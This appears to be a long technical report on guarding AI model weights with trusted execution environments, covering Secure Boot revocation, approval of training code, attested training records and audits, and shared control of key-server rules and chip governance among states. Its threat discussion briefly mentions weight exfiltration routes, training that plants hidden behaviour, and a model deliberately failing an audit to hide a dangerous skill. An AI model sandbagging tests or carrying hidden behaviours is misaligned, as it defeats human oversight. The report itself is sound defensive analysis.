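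Microsoft has repeatedly put off making the withdrawal compulsory. A June 2024 note on a post by Ogbuanya (2024), a Microsoft employee, described the timetable as "under evaluation". Microsoft later told administrators in its instructions that enforcement would not begin before January 2026 and would follow at least six months' notice. In mid-2026 the instructions still gave no date. In March 2026, a staff member at Microsoft (2026) told an administrator that the company had no plans to put the 2011 certificates in general on the deny list, because existing start-up components depend on them. He added that Microsoft does recommend denying the boot manager's certificate in the long run.

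Attackers took advantage of the delay. In October 2026, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* described a bootkit similar to BlackLotus that uses the same flaw. Spies had used it early that year against diplomatic agencies in Central Asia, four years after Microsoft fixed the boot manager. According to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*, every victim's copy of Windows was fully updated, but their administrators had not taken the separate manual step that denies the old certificate. A Kaspersky researcher quoted in UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* said administrators usually do nothing more after installing updates, and the instructions for that step are deep within Microsoft's website.

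The 2011 boot manager certificate expired on October 19, 2026, but PCs still accept the old boot managers. *What the BlackX bootkit means for patched Windows PCs* (Owen, 2026) cites Kaspersky's statement that the expiry does not block the vulnerable files. Withdrawing approval of the old boot managers was therefore still optional in late 2026.

Expiry may even make later withdrawals harder. A different 2011 certificate, which signs updates to the deny list, expired in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains that PCs without the replacement certificate still start normally but no longer receive new protections for the start-up process.

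A developer with one key server can withdraw a build much faster than Microsoft could, because it only has to edit one rule on its own machine. A mistake makes the weights temporarily unavailable but doesn't stop anyone's computer from starting. If the developer ships encrypted weights to hundreds of customers who run their own key servers, the task becomes more like Microsoft's. Each customer has to install the new minimum or list, and some will postpone it for fear of interrupting a working service.

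## Approving training and evaluation code

The inference program in the earlier example changed 40 times in a year. A researcher may change a training program 40 times in a week, because trying variations is most of the job. Each variation handles unencrypted weights, so each needs some form of approval.

Training also sends far more data out of the TEE than answering prompts does. Answers are short, so a limit on outbound traffic makes stealing the weights slow. But a training program has to write out the weights. Every few hours it saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and everything else it needs to resume after a failure, and at the end it saves the finished model. A well-designed program encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves the TEE, but a traffic limit can't distinguish a checkpoint encrypted with the developer's key from an extra copy that a malicious program has encrypted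 with a thief's key.

Training a large model can use thousands of AI chips across hundreds of machines. The key server has to check every machine, including any replacement that joins during training. The machines also have to check one another, because one machine running unapproved code could collect weights and training data from the others.

### The parts of a training program

A training program works in small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error. The results are called gradients, and a part of the program called the optimiser uses them to adjust the weights. When several chips process different examples, they exchange gradients at every step to keep their copies of the model identical.

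| Part | A routine edit | What a malicious edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline, which selects and orders the examples | Skip documents under 100 words | Add examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Training framework, such as PyTorch | Install the latest release | Copy weights or data from memory |
| Optimiser | Change how far each step moves the weights | Hide training records in the weights for someone to extract later |
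| Communication between chips | Send gradients in larger batches | Send a copy to a machine outside the TEEs |
| Checkpoint writer | Save every two hours instead of every four | Encrypt an extra copy with a thief's key |

Suppose three hospitals contribute patient records to a training run, and a researcher edits the optimiser. Under signer approval, the developer signs the new build, while under exact-build approval, the developer and the three hospitals each add its measurement to their lists. If one measurement covers the whole program, an edit to any of the five parts requires the same approvals. Thirty such edits in a month would need 30 signatures or 120 list entries.

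The hospitals may not be able to judge those entries, because the training code may itself be secret. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Le and colleagues, 2026) includes training and fine-tuning code among the things that AI developers now have to share with cloud providers. A developer that wants to hide a better optimiser from its competitors won't publish its training code.

Many experiments change only a number in a settings file, not the code. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. If the attestation evidence leaves out that file, both rules accept any settings. This is convenient, but the same file may also specify the dataset and where checkpoints are saved. If the measurement covers the file, every learning rate the researcher tries counts as a new build.

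Phala's *Private Training*, a commercial service, uses approval by exact build. One hash covers the framework, the training script and the settings file, and several parties jointly approve that hash on a blockchain. Each data owner encrypts its records with a key derived partly from the hash, which ties the records to one exact combination of code and settings. Changing the learning rate would therefore seem to require the parties to approve a new hash and the data owners to encrypt their records again.

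A developer could reduce the work with the two-layer design. The base would contain the communication code and the checkpoint writer, both of which can move data out of the TEE, and researchers could freely edit the optimiser and the data pipeline above it. But researchers need to see how a run is going, so the base has to release some information, such as the model's average error after each step. Even if it releases only one four-byte number every 16 seconds, a malicious optimiser could use those numbers to leak a 2,000-byte patient record in just over two hours. The optimiser could also hide patient records in the weights, which matters if the finished model goes to someone who can inspect it.

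Researchers also lose some of their usual tools inside a TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed tracing of the chip's work and restricts its precise timers, because both could reveal secrets. To find out why a run is slow, a researcher may have to reproduce the problem on an unprotected machine with non-secret data.

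### Destroying the plaintext or never holding it

An inference service can protect only the copy of the weights it receives. If the developer trained the model on ordinary machines, unencrypted copies exist before the key server is involved. For models that need RAND's two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the developer may want to keep the weights secret from the start of training, even from itself. They describe two ways to do this.

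The developer can train on ordinary servers with strong conventional security, encrypt the finished weights for the inference service, and immediately destroy every unencrypted copy. This lets researchers keep working much as they do now. But the weights are exposed throughout training, and the approval rule doesn't control the training code. Outsiders also can't verify that every unencrypted copy was destroyed, since an employee might have copied a checkpoint weeks earlier.

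Alternatively, the developer can train inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there for inference, so that nobody at the company ever holds them in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the design of such a system as outside their paper's scope. Every later use of the model would also need an approved program. That includes fine-tuning, testing and studying the model's internal workings, which researchers normally do by opening a file of weights. If the developer alone controls the approval rule, it can still get the weights by approving a program that exports them.

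### The cost of protected training

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a user exchanges with a chatbot, and in a confidential system they have to encrypt it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common arrangement in which every chip has a full copy of the model and the chips pass gradients around a ring. With *n* chips, one exchange takes *n* − 1 steps to add up the gradients and another *n* − 1 to distribute the totals. At each of these steps a chip performs two cryptographic tasks: it encrypts what it sends, adding a tag that reveals tampering, and it decrypts what it receives and checks the tag. If a training step needs *k* exchanges, the number of tasks per chip is

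4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

For GPT-2 XL, an older language model from OpenAI, *k* was 142. Four chips gave 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 tasks, and each training step took 41.6 times as long as without protection. The slowdown averaged 8.68 times across six models.

Lee and colleagues greatly reduced the slowdown by changing one setting, the amount of gradient data in each exchange. Increasing it cut the number of exchanges to 9, and GPT-2 XL then ran 3.03 times slower than normal. A researcher would want to tune this setting freely, but exact-build approval that covers the settings file would need a new entry for every value.

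Lee and colleagues measured these slowdowns using encryption software they wrote to imitate the hardware's protection, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for this kind of protected training. On a single H100, the software matched the real protection to within 16 percent, but they could not make that comparison for traffic between chips.

Asad and Grunseid later measured real protection on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips:

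| Model | Normal training step | Protected training step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, mostly 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, using only some of them for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the chips. The two studies divide the work among chips differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the measurements on real hardware are better evidence of the overhead a developer would face today. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, the company behind Kettle, so they have an interest in reporting low figures.

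Neither study measured training across several machines. A network card can normally read an AI chip's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so gradients have to pass through each machine's main processor. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between a chip and the main processor.

That figure allows a rough estimate of the time added when machines exchange gradients. At two bytes per gradient, the 41-billion-parameter model produces 82 gigabytes of gradients, or about 10 gigabytes for each of the eight chips. If two such machines train together, each chip needs about a second to send its share and another to receive, which could add 13 percent to a 15.8-second step, not counting network delays. With many machines in a ring, each chip sends and receives nearly twice as much. Hardware that gives network cards direct access to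 protected memory could remove the detour, but Asad and Grunseid did not have it.

Phala advertises training with encrypted gradients across several machines with NVIDIA H200 chips. A customer should ask for measurements, since the published studies cover only single-machine setups.

Fine-tuning is a more practical use for now, because it can often fit on one machine. Tinfoil (2026) reports that Workshop Labs is building a private system for fine-tuning and inference on Tinfoil's infrastructure. Workshop Labs' customers send sensitive data to adapt leading open-weight models, so only the data and the adapted weights are secret. Tinfoil's TEEs can span several NVIDIA chips, and the customer's software checks the service against a public transparency log. Tinfoil also offers a debug mode in a separate environment, which would help with failed experiments, provided that the customer's rule prevents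 real data from being sent there.

### Records of how a model was trained

As the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out, weights are generally not reproducible, so an auditor can't confirm where they came from by repeating the training. The machine that does the training has to produce evidence of their origin.

AICert, an open-source tool from the French company Mithril Security, does this for fine-tuning:

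1. The user's software starts a virtual machine from a fixed operating-system image and checks its attestation.
2. It sends a settings file for Axolotl, a fine-tuning program. The file names the model, the dataset and the training settings.
3. The machine trains the model and records the inputs and the final weights in the last two measurement registers of a TPM.
4. It returns the weights with a signed report of the registers.

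The operating-system image stays the same from one experiment to the next. AICert doesn't require anyone to approve the settings file beforehand. It records what the researcher did, and someone else decides later whether to accept the result. This avoids delaying experiments, but it can't stop a malicious experiment from copying secret data. A TPM doesn't encrypt the machine's memory, so a TPM alone wouldn't hide the weights from the cloud provider.

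Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert certifies only that specific code ran on some data, and that someone has to check the code and data separately. Mithril's *AICert v1.0* overstates this when it says the tool lets AI companies prove that they didn't train a model on copyrighted or biased data. Nobody can tell from the hash of a secret dataset who owns the text in it. The project's status is unclear, because Mithril has announced version 1.0 but its website still describes AICert as under development and invites people to test a beta.

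Large datasets are also difficult to measure, because training programs usually shuffle their examples and an ordinary measurement register gives a different value for each order. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100, uses a multiset hash, which ignores order. In a toy version, the program adds up the hashes of the records, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Hashes of 17, 42 and 58 add up to 117, which leaves 20 whatever the order. If a record with hash 43 replaces the one with hash 42, the result is 21. The program can update the total as it reads each record.

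Different companies may also handle different stages of a model's development, such as general training, fine-tuning and compression. *Atlas* (2025) combines signed records from each stage, protected by trusted hardware and transparency logs, so a buyer can trace a model from deployment back to training.

### Training runs that leave no record

An attested record can link a training program, its settings, a dataset and starting weights to the finished weights. If the hardware is sound, the record shows that those inputs produced those weights on that machine. It doesn't show that the dataset was lawful or that no example in it taught the model a hidden behaviour. The starting weights also need their own record, because without one the developer could have trained them on anything.

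The record also can't show that this was the only run. The developer could take weights 71 to a machine without a TEE and train them further on data it promised not to use. The record for 71 would remain valid and would not include the second run. A hospital can protect itself by sending prompts only to a TEE that reports weights 71, but the developer could still give the other model to someone who doesn't ask for a record.

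A government that wants to limit dangerous training has a harder problem than the hospital, because it cares about models that never reach a cooperative customer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the governance team at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, calls the reasons for using TEEs to monitor AI development compelling. It also acknowledges sceptics' doubts that TEEs could work under an international treaty. Even perfect TEEs would report only the runs inside them, so inspectors would need another way to find chips the developer hadn't declared.

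### Schnabl and colleagues' Attestable Audits

A training record says little about how a model behaves. To find that out, somebody has to test it, and the two sides often don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test inside a TEE that hides each side's secrets from the other. (Imamura's similarly named attestable audit mainly tests secret source code.)

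Suppose the full model has hash 52 and the auditor's code and questions together have hash 37. The protocol has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit machine, a TEE compresses it and signs a statement that model 52 became model 19. A developer with a small model can skip this stage.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE, then send it their encrypted files. The TEE runs the auditor's code on model 19 in a sandbox and publishes the score in a transparency log, with a signed statement linking it to hashes 19 and 37.
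3. **Use.** A new TEE fetches the signed statements and includes them in its own attestation report. It loads the developer's model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

The developer approves the TEE's public base by its exact measurement, and the base runs audit code that the developer has never seen. That code can read the unencrypted weights, so the developer relies on the base to release only one overall result. If the base did not limit the result's length, a dishonest auditor could return the weights as the "score".

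The published pseudocode for the second stage signs the hashes of the model and the audit but not the score, although the accompanying text says that the statement covers the score. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, an attacker could change the score without invalidating the signature.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some meant to provoke a toxic answer). The last column gives results for the uncompressed model on an ordinary NVIDIA L40S chip.

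| | TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, L40S chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (1 is identical) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The cost on the processor with a TEE was about 48 times the cost on the L40S chip. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the processor without a TEE ($2.61 against $0.12). At 1.84 tokens per second, an audit that generates 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the L40S.

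Most of the difference arises because Nitro Enclaves couldn't use an AI chip, so the model had to run on a main processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. That now looks pessimistic, because Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured protected inference on B200 chips was about 1 to 3 percent slower than ordinary inference.

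Protected AI chips would also reduce the need for compression. The signed statement from the first stage proves that model 19 is a compressed copy of model 52, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed and full models differed by 7.5 percentage points in accuracy on MMLU, though the test settings also differed slightly. A dishonest developer might try to train a model that behaves badly only at full precision.

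The choice between the two approval rules also applies to the audit. If the auditor corrects a wrong answer in the question set, the hash changes, for example from 37 to 38, and a user who requires audit 37 will reject a model tested with the corrected version. Accepting any audit signed by that auditor avoids this problem, but the user must then trust the auditor not to sign an easier test for a favoured developer. Under either rule, the user can't read the questions and relies on the regulator, who has seen them and agreed to the test.

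Fine-tuning the model changes its hash, so the developer has to repeat the audit after even a small update. A genuine score can still mislead if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, for instance to hide a dangerous skill.

Users also have to trust the TEE's manufacturer, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each user can rely on the one they trust. But every additional machine receives the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any machine could expose both.

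## Who may change the approval rule

An attacker who can edit the key server's rule can get his own program approved with a single edit. Under signer approval, he replaces K with the hash of his own public key, and under exact-build approval, he adds his program's measurement to the list. The key server then gives his program the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone allowed to edit the rule can in effect decrypt the weights. So can anyone who can grant editing rights, since he can grant them to himself.

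An attacker might obtain those rights by deceiving an employee, taking over a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider.

### Three places for the key server

The most convenient key server is the cloud provider's own key management service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits that key's policy to give himself access, and decrypts the weights. The attack requires no TEE, stolen signing key or flaw in the inference program. The provider could do much the same, because it runs the key service.

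The developer can instead run the key server on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider. This prevents an attacker from changing the rule through the cloud account, but someone who breaks into the developer's machine, or an employee who administers it, can still change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the protection when they say this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the rule.

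The third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, as RAND's condition on the key requires. The host's administrator then can't reach the rule in memory. But somebody must be able to change the rule, or no new build could run. If the rule is part of the key server's measured code, changing it means starting a new key server and having the old one transfer its key. If the rule is a separate file, the key server has to accept new versions from people who hold certain signing keys, who can then approve any code. If they lose those signing keys, the developer may be unable to approve another build.

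| Where the key server runs | Who can admit any code | What the developer has to build |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The developer's account administrators, anyone who takes over their accounts, and the provider | Very little |
| The developer's own machine | That machine's administrators and anyone who takes over their accounts | Attestation checks, safe key storage and a secure connection to the TEE |
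| Inside the TEE | Whoever can authorise a new rule | Attestation checks, safe key storage, a way to update the rule and a way to survive restarts |

### Key servers run by different parties

In 2025, Anthropic said it was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers, but it didn't describe how they would work. One way would be to split the data key between two organisations.

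Suppose the data key is 46. The developer's key server holds 17 and an auditor's key server holds 29. The TEE sends each server an attestation report, receives both numbers and adds them, subtracting 97 if the total is 97 or more. Someone who has only the 17 learns nothing about the key, because the other number could be anything from 0 to 96. The attacker in the Amazon example could still edit the developer's rule, but would get only the 17.

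The two organisations can use different kinds of rule. The developer could accept any build signed with K while the auditor accepts only builds on its list. A build then runs only if it passes both checks, so a thief with the developer's signing key can't run his own program unless the auditor lists it.

The split doesn't bind the developer if the developer created the key on an ordinary machine, since it could have kept a copy. A TEE could create and split the key instead. Even then, a developer that trained the model outside a TEE may still have the unencrypted weights and could run them anywhere. An outside organisation can veto code only for the copies of the weights that its key protects.

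### The arithmetic of shared approval

Several people or organisations can also share control of a single rule. Suppose each approver has a 5 percent chance of falling under an attacker's control during a year, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when an urgent fix needs approval. Suppose also that these events are independent.

If any two of three approvers can change the rule, the attacker must control at least two. The probability is

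3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent.

The first term covers the three ways of controlling exactly two approvers, and the second covers controlling all three. An urgent fix has to wait if at least two approvers are unavailable, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

| Approvals needed | Attacker can approve code | Urgent fix has to wait |
|---|---|---|
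| The only approver | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 27% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring two of three approvers makes an attack less likely and delays fewer urgent fixes than relying on a single approver. Requiring all three makes an attack very unlikely but delays more than a quarter of urgent fixes. Three of five is better than two of three on both counts, if the developer can find five people competent to judge the code.

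Approvers are rarely independent of one another. They may use the same laptops, log in through the same system, work for the same employer and answer to the same courts. They may all depend on one build server, as the approvers at Bybit depended on one web application. If they use the same AI model to review the code, they may all miss the same back door.

A small weakness shared by all three approvers can add more risk than all their separate weaknesses combined. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one attack captures all three at once, the chance that an attacker can approve code rises from 0.7 to 1.7 percent when two approvals are required, and from about 0.01 to 1 percent when all three are. Requiring the third approval then reduces the risk by a much smaller proportion, and it still delays 27 percent of urgent fixes. A developer would do better to have one approver check a separately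 built copy on separate equipment.

Different changes can also need different numbers of approvals. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest this for AI chips that enforce rules on their own use. Applied to a key server, the thresholds might be:

- **Withdraw a build:** any one of three. An attacker has a 14 percent chance of being able to interrupt the service, but the developer can recover from an interruption and can't recover stolen weights.
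- **Add a build:** two of three.
- **Change who the approvers are:** all three. Otherwise an attacker who controlled two of them for an hour could install his own people and keep control after the original two recovered their accounts.

The software that counts the approvals needs the same protection. If one administrator can change "two of three" to "one of three", the rule effectively has one approver.

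### Four settings

How much the choice between signers and exact builds matters depends on who distrusts whom.

| Setting | Who can block a build | Who only learns of it | Who sees the source | Urgent fix under signer approval | Urgent fix under exact-build approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer guarding against its own insiders | The developer's chosen approvers | Other staff, through internal records | The developer's reviewers | Approvers sign it | Approvers add it to the developer's list |
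| A developer and a cloud provider that distrust each other | Either company | The hospital | Both companies, if they share it | Both companies sign it | Each company adds it to its own list |
| An outside auditor or regulator | The developer, and the outsider if it holds a key or a required signature | The public, and the outsider if it can only read a log | The developer and the outsider | The outsider signs it, or has let the developer sign alone | The outsider adds it to its list |
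| States verifying an agreement | Each state whose approval is required | The other states | All the states, for the code that checks the rules | The required states sign it | Each required state adds it to its list |

A developer worried about its own staff can choose every approver and show them all the source. Signer approval works well here because the rule rarely changes and is easy to guard, but an employee could misuse the signing service. An exact list stops that employee if a different team controls the list. However, the team in the earlier example would have to approve a new entry about every nine days, and people who approve routine requests tend to stop reading them. The small loader that handles the key changes less often, so the developer can require both a signature and a list entry for it.

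The developer and the cloud provider each have a veto already, since the provider can refuse to start a program and the developer's key server can withhold the key. But the provider doesn't know what the program does with customers' prompts. It could find out if it had the source code and a reproducible build. If the developer only signs the builds, the provider must either trust them or refuse to run them. If both companies must approve every fix, and each is independently available 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

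An auditor or regulator has no veto unless it is given one, for example by holding part of the data key or by a rule that requires its signature. If it can only read a public log, it may object too late to protect the weights. If the auditor examines and signs each build separately, the two kinds of approval become very similar, because each signature covers one exact measurement. The main remaining difference is that the auditor can withdraw approval of an exact build by deleting it from its list, whereas a signature stays valid until someone raises the minimum version or blocks the build. If the auditor instead lets the developer sign future releases, its examination does not cover those releases.

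Urgent fixes are hardest with an outside auditor, because the developer must either keep the flawed build running or stop the service until the auditor has examined the new one. The parties could agree to let the developer approve a build on its own for 48 hours. That keeps the hospital's service running, but a dishonest employee who obtained one of these approvals would have far more time than he needed to steal the weights. For very dangerous models, it is safer to let the developer withdraw approval on its own but approve new code only with the auditor's agreement.

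### Developer control or outside approval

A developer has good reasons to want sole control over changes to the rule. It knows the code best and can act within minutes of discovering a flaw, while an outside approver may need days to understand the change. Every outsider who reads the source is another person for a spy to recruit or a hacker to target. Sole control also makes responsibility clearer, because if the weights leak through an approved build, the developer and an auditor can't blame each other for hiding or missing the flaw.

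The developer can keep some of these advantages under outside approval, although the following measures don't make the review itself fast. The developer can keep the power to withdraw builds at once, so that waiting for the outsider delays only the replacement. Auditors can read the source on the developer's premises, or rely partly on certified tests run inside a TEE. The parties can also agree that the auditor is responsible for one narrow question, such as whether the program can send weights anywhere, and the developer for everything else.

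Requiring outside approval prevents the developer from changing the rule alone. If a foreign auditor must agree, a court order to the developer alone isn't enough to admit a special build. A chief executive under commercial pressure can't drop a restriction overnight, and neither can a thief who takes over the developer's accounts. No internal procedure gives a customer or government the same assurance, because the people who wrote the procedure can change it.

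Developers can answer that a veto does little good if the approver doesn't understand what it approves. An auditor that receives a hash and a short description every week will probably approve whatever arrives. A veto also gives the approver leverage. A regulator could delay a security fix to demand an unrelated concession, and a rival government could withhold approval altogether.

Who should be able to change the approval rule depends largely on whether the developer itself is considered a threat. If the danger is an outside thief or a single bad employee, the developer can get most of the protection by dividing approval among its own staff and a second key server, without losing speed. If the hospital or a government fears the developer itself, an outside party needs a veto, and that veto must cover every usable copy of the weights.

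### Chips that accept updates from several states

The most detailed proposals for approval by governments concern the AI chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add two parts to a chip: a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's work and can stop it, and a secure enclosure that shows or resists tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe the engineering in a 2025 series commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the use of FlexHEGs between states.

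The guarantee processor's own software needs updates, and the chip has to decide which ones to accept. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the processor hashes the update, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, and ignores any signer it has already counted. It accepts the update once it has valid signatures from *k* different signers out of *n*. Without the check for repeats, one state could be counted several times. The procedure doesn't compare version numbers, so an old update with enough signatures would also pass. The design therefore needs separate protection against rollback.

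This is signer approval with several signers. Each signature covers the hash of one update, so the states know exactly what they are approving. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every major state or bloc on a short list must sign an update. They also consider letting *k* of *n* votes suffice, and say that a state would need *n* − *k* votes to block an update, but it would actually need *n* − *k* + 1. For example, if two of three votes are enough, a state needs two votes to block an update, because with only one, the other two votes could still approve it. A major state would probably insist on having enough votes to block updates, since other states could otherwise impose rules that slow down only its chips.

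Requiring everyone's agreement has opposite effects on a key server and a FlexHEG chip. A key server refuses every program until the approvers admit it, so the most cautious approver can block any new program. A FlexHEG chip follows its current rules until the states agree on new ones, so the state most willing to take risks can block a new restriction. Negotiators would have to settle what happens when the parties disagree, as well as how many signatures a change needs.

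### Expiring rules and the power to refuse

An operator who dislikes a new rule could refuse to install it. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each update expire after a limited time, for example three months, after which the chip locks unless it has a newer one. But a state could then make every chip lock by refusing to sign updates. If it had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, it could disable everyone else's this way.

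Letting a smaller group of states extend the current rules could reduce that danger. With the same probabilities as before, three states that must all sign would miss an urgent deadline 27 percent of the time. If any one of them could extend the old rules, the chance that none was available would fall to 0.1 percent, but the chance that an attacker could extend them would be 14 percent. A state that seemed honest could also abuse this power by agreeing to a stricter update, secretly signing an extension of the old rules, and continuing to use them in some of its data centres.

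Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies:

- More states have to sign an extension. Too high a number again lets a few of them hold up the system.
- Chips report which version they run and refuse to go back to an older one. A state can still claim that some chips were lost in transit and use them in a secret data centre.
- Each state's signing key stays in a device that numbers every signature, so the state can't secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

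Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates. The chip needs a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence states the lowest version allowed. This works like a minimum security version at a key server, except that the chip makes the check. Operators can deliver licences without an internet connection, which suits isolated data centres. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore an update for up to three months.

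The proposals also include a right to some computation that no later update can remove. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small clusters could always run anything, and that workloads approved once by certain authorities, such as inference on models found to be safe, could stay approved forever. This would protect users from a government that wanted to censor a particular model. But if build 39 in the 40-build example had permanent approval, nobody could withdraw it when its flaw came to light. Petrie and Aarne accept that nobody could fix a flaw in a permanent fallback version without the users' cooperation.

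### States that only receive reports

Aarne and Petrie call the arrangement above, which lets states block computation, a ruleset-based agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they have done but enforce nothing, so no state has a veto over anyone's code. Each state decides how to respond if another breaks the terms.

A verification-based agreement may last longer than a ruleset, even though it is weaker. Under a ruleset, a state could find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that fixes it. The other states would still be bound until they found a way to remove the rules from their own chips. Under a verification-based agreement, they could resume unrestricted work as soon as they detected the breach.

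A state has less reason to break the agreement if its rivals would respond quickly. Suppose it values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, it expects 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so it gains by cheating unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 11 percent. Aarne and Petrie's own model gives a similar figure, 10 percent. If its rivals respond quickly and its chance of winning is only 60 percent, the state expects 0.9 and has no reason to cheat even if a race is safe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is simplistic, and real governments may value the outcomes differently.

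Either agreement needs hardware that rival states trust. States could design the guarantee processor together as an open-source project and justify each design choice, which would make a secret weakness harder to insert. If they can't cooperate that closely, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. This would let every state see the code that checks the rules without seeing the AI developers' own programs.

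Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000 and a state has planted 1,000 altered ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device, which such a sample would almost certainly miss.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready by 2027, because companies were planning to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030. They estimated that once a manufacturer starts work, chips with the feature built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in advanced AI development. On that estimate, even a manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would miss 2027. Adding parts to existing chips could take two to four years if it went smoothly.

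### The "near-term" rating of attested inference

Key servers and TEEs need less new hardware. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari rated inference inside a TEE that attests its code as near-term, meaning that the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion.

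Ansari's reason is that suppliers such as Google, Amazon and NVIDIA sell the parts but not the finished service. Customers of the main AI services from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't request attested inference through the ordinary programming interface. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology.

The rating is reasonable for those four services but too cautious for the technology as a whole, because Apple and Meta already run attested inference for consumers. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure, reasoning that its OpenAI service largely duplicates OpenAI's own, but Azure also has a confidential inference service. The company documents date from May 2026, before OpenAI announced its tests of Private Inference. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

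Ansari also finds that none of the 20 mechanisms gives adequate protection when a state itself runs the model. Three, including attested inference, have partial value, and the other 17 are inadequate. A state could run its own machines outside any regulated service, or compromise the keys that sign attestation reports. The attacks on server processors since 2025 make key compromise more than a theoretical risk.

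A regulator can also use attested inference to check which code ran, but not to decide which code should be allowed to run. A law requiring attested inference would still have to specify who approves the code and who can overrule them.

### Law and company policy

Legal duties on the developers of advanced models have mostly depended on how much computing went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari finds that these thresholds attach no duties to inference, and that no legal framework yet exists for compelling attestation in a form that protects users' privacy. Jurisdiction would complicate such a framework. A user in one country might send a prompt to a company in a second, which processes it in a data centre in a third, on chips designed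 in a fourth. Each of the four governments might want a say in the key server's rule.

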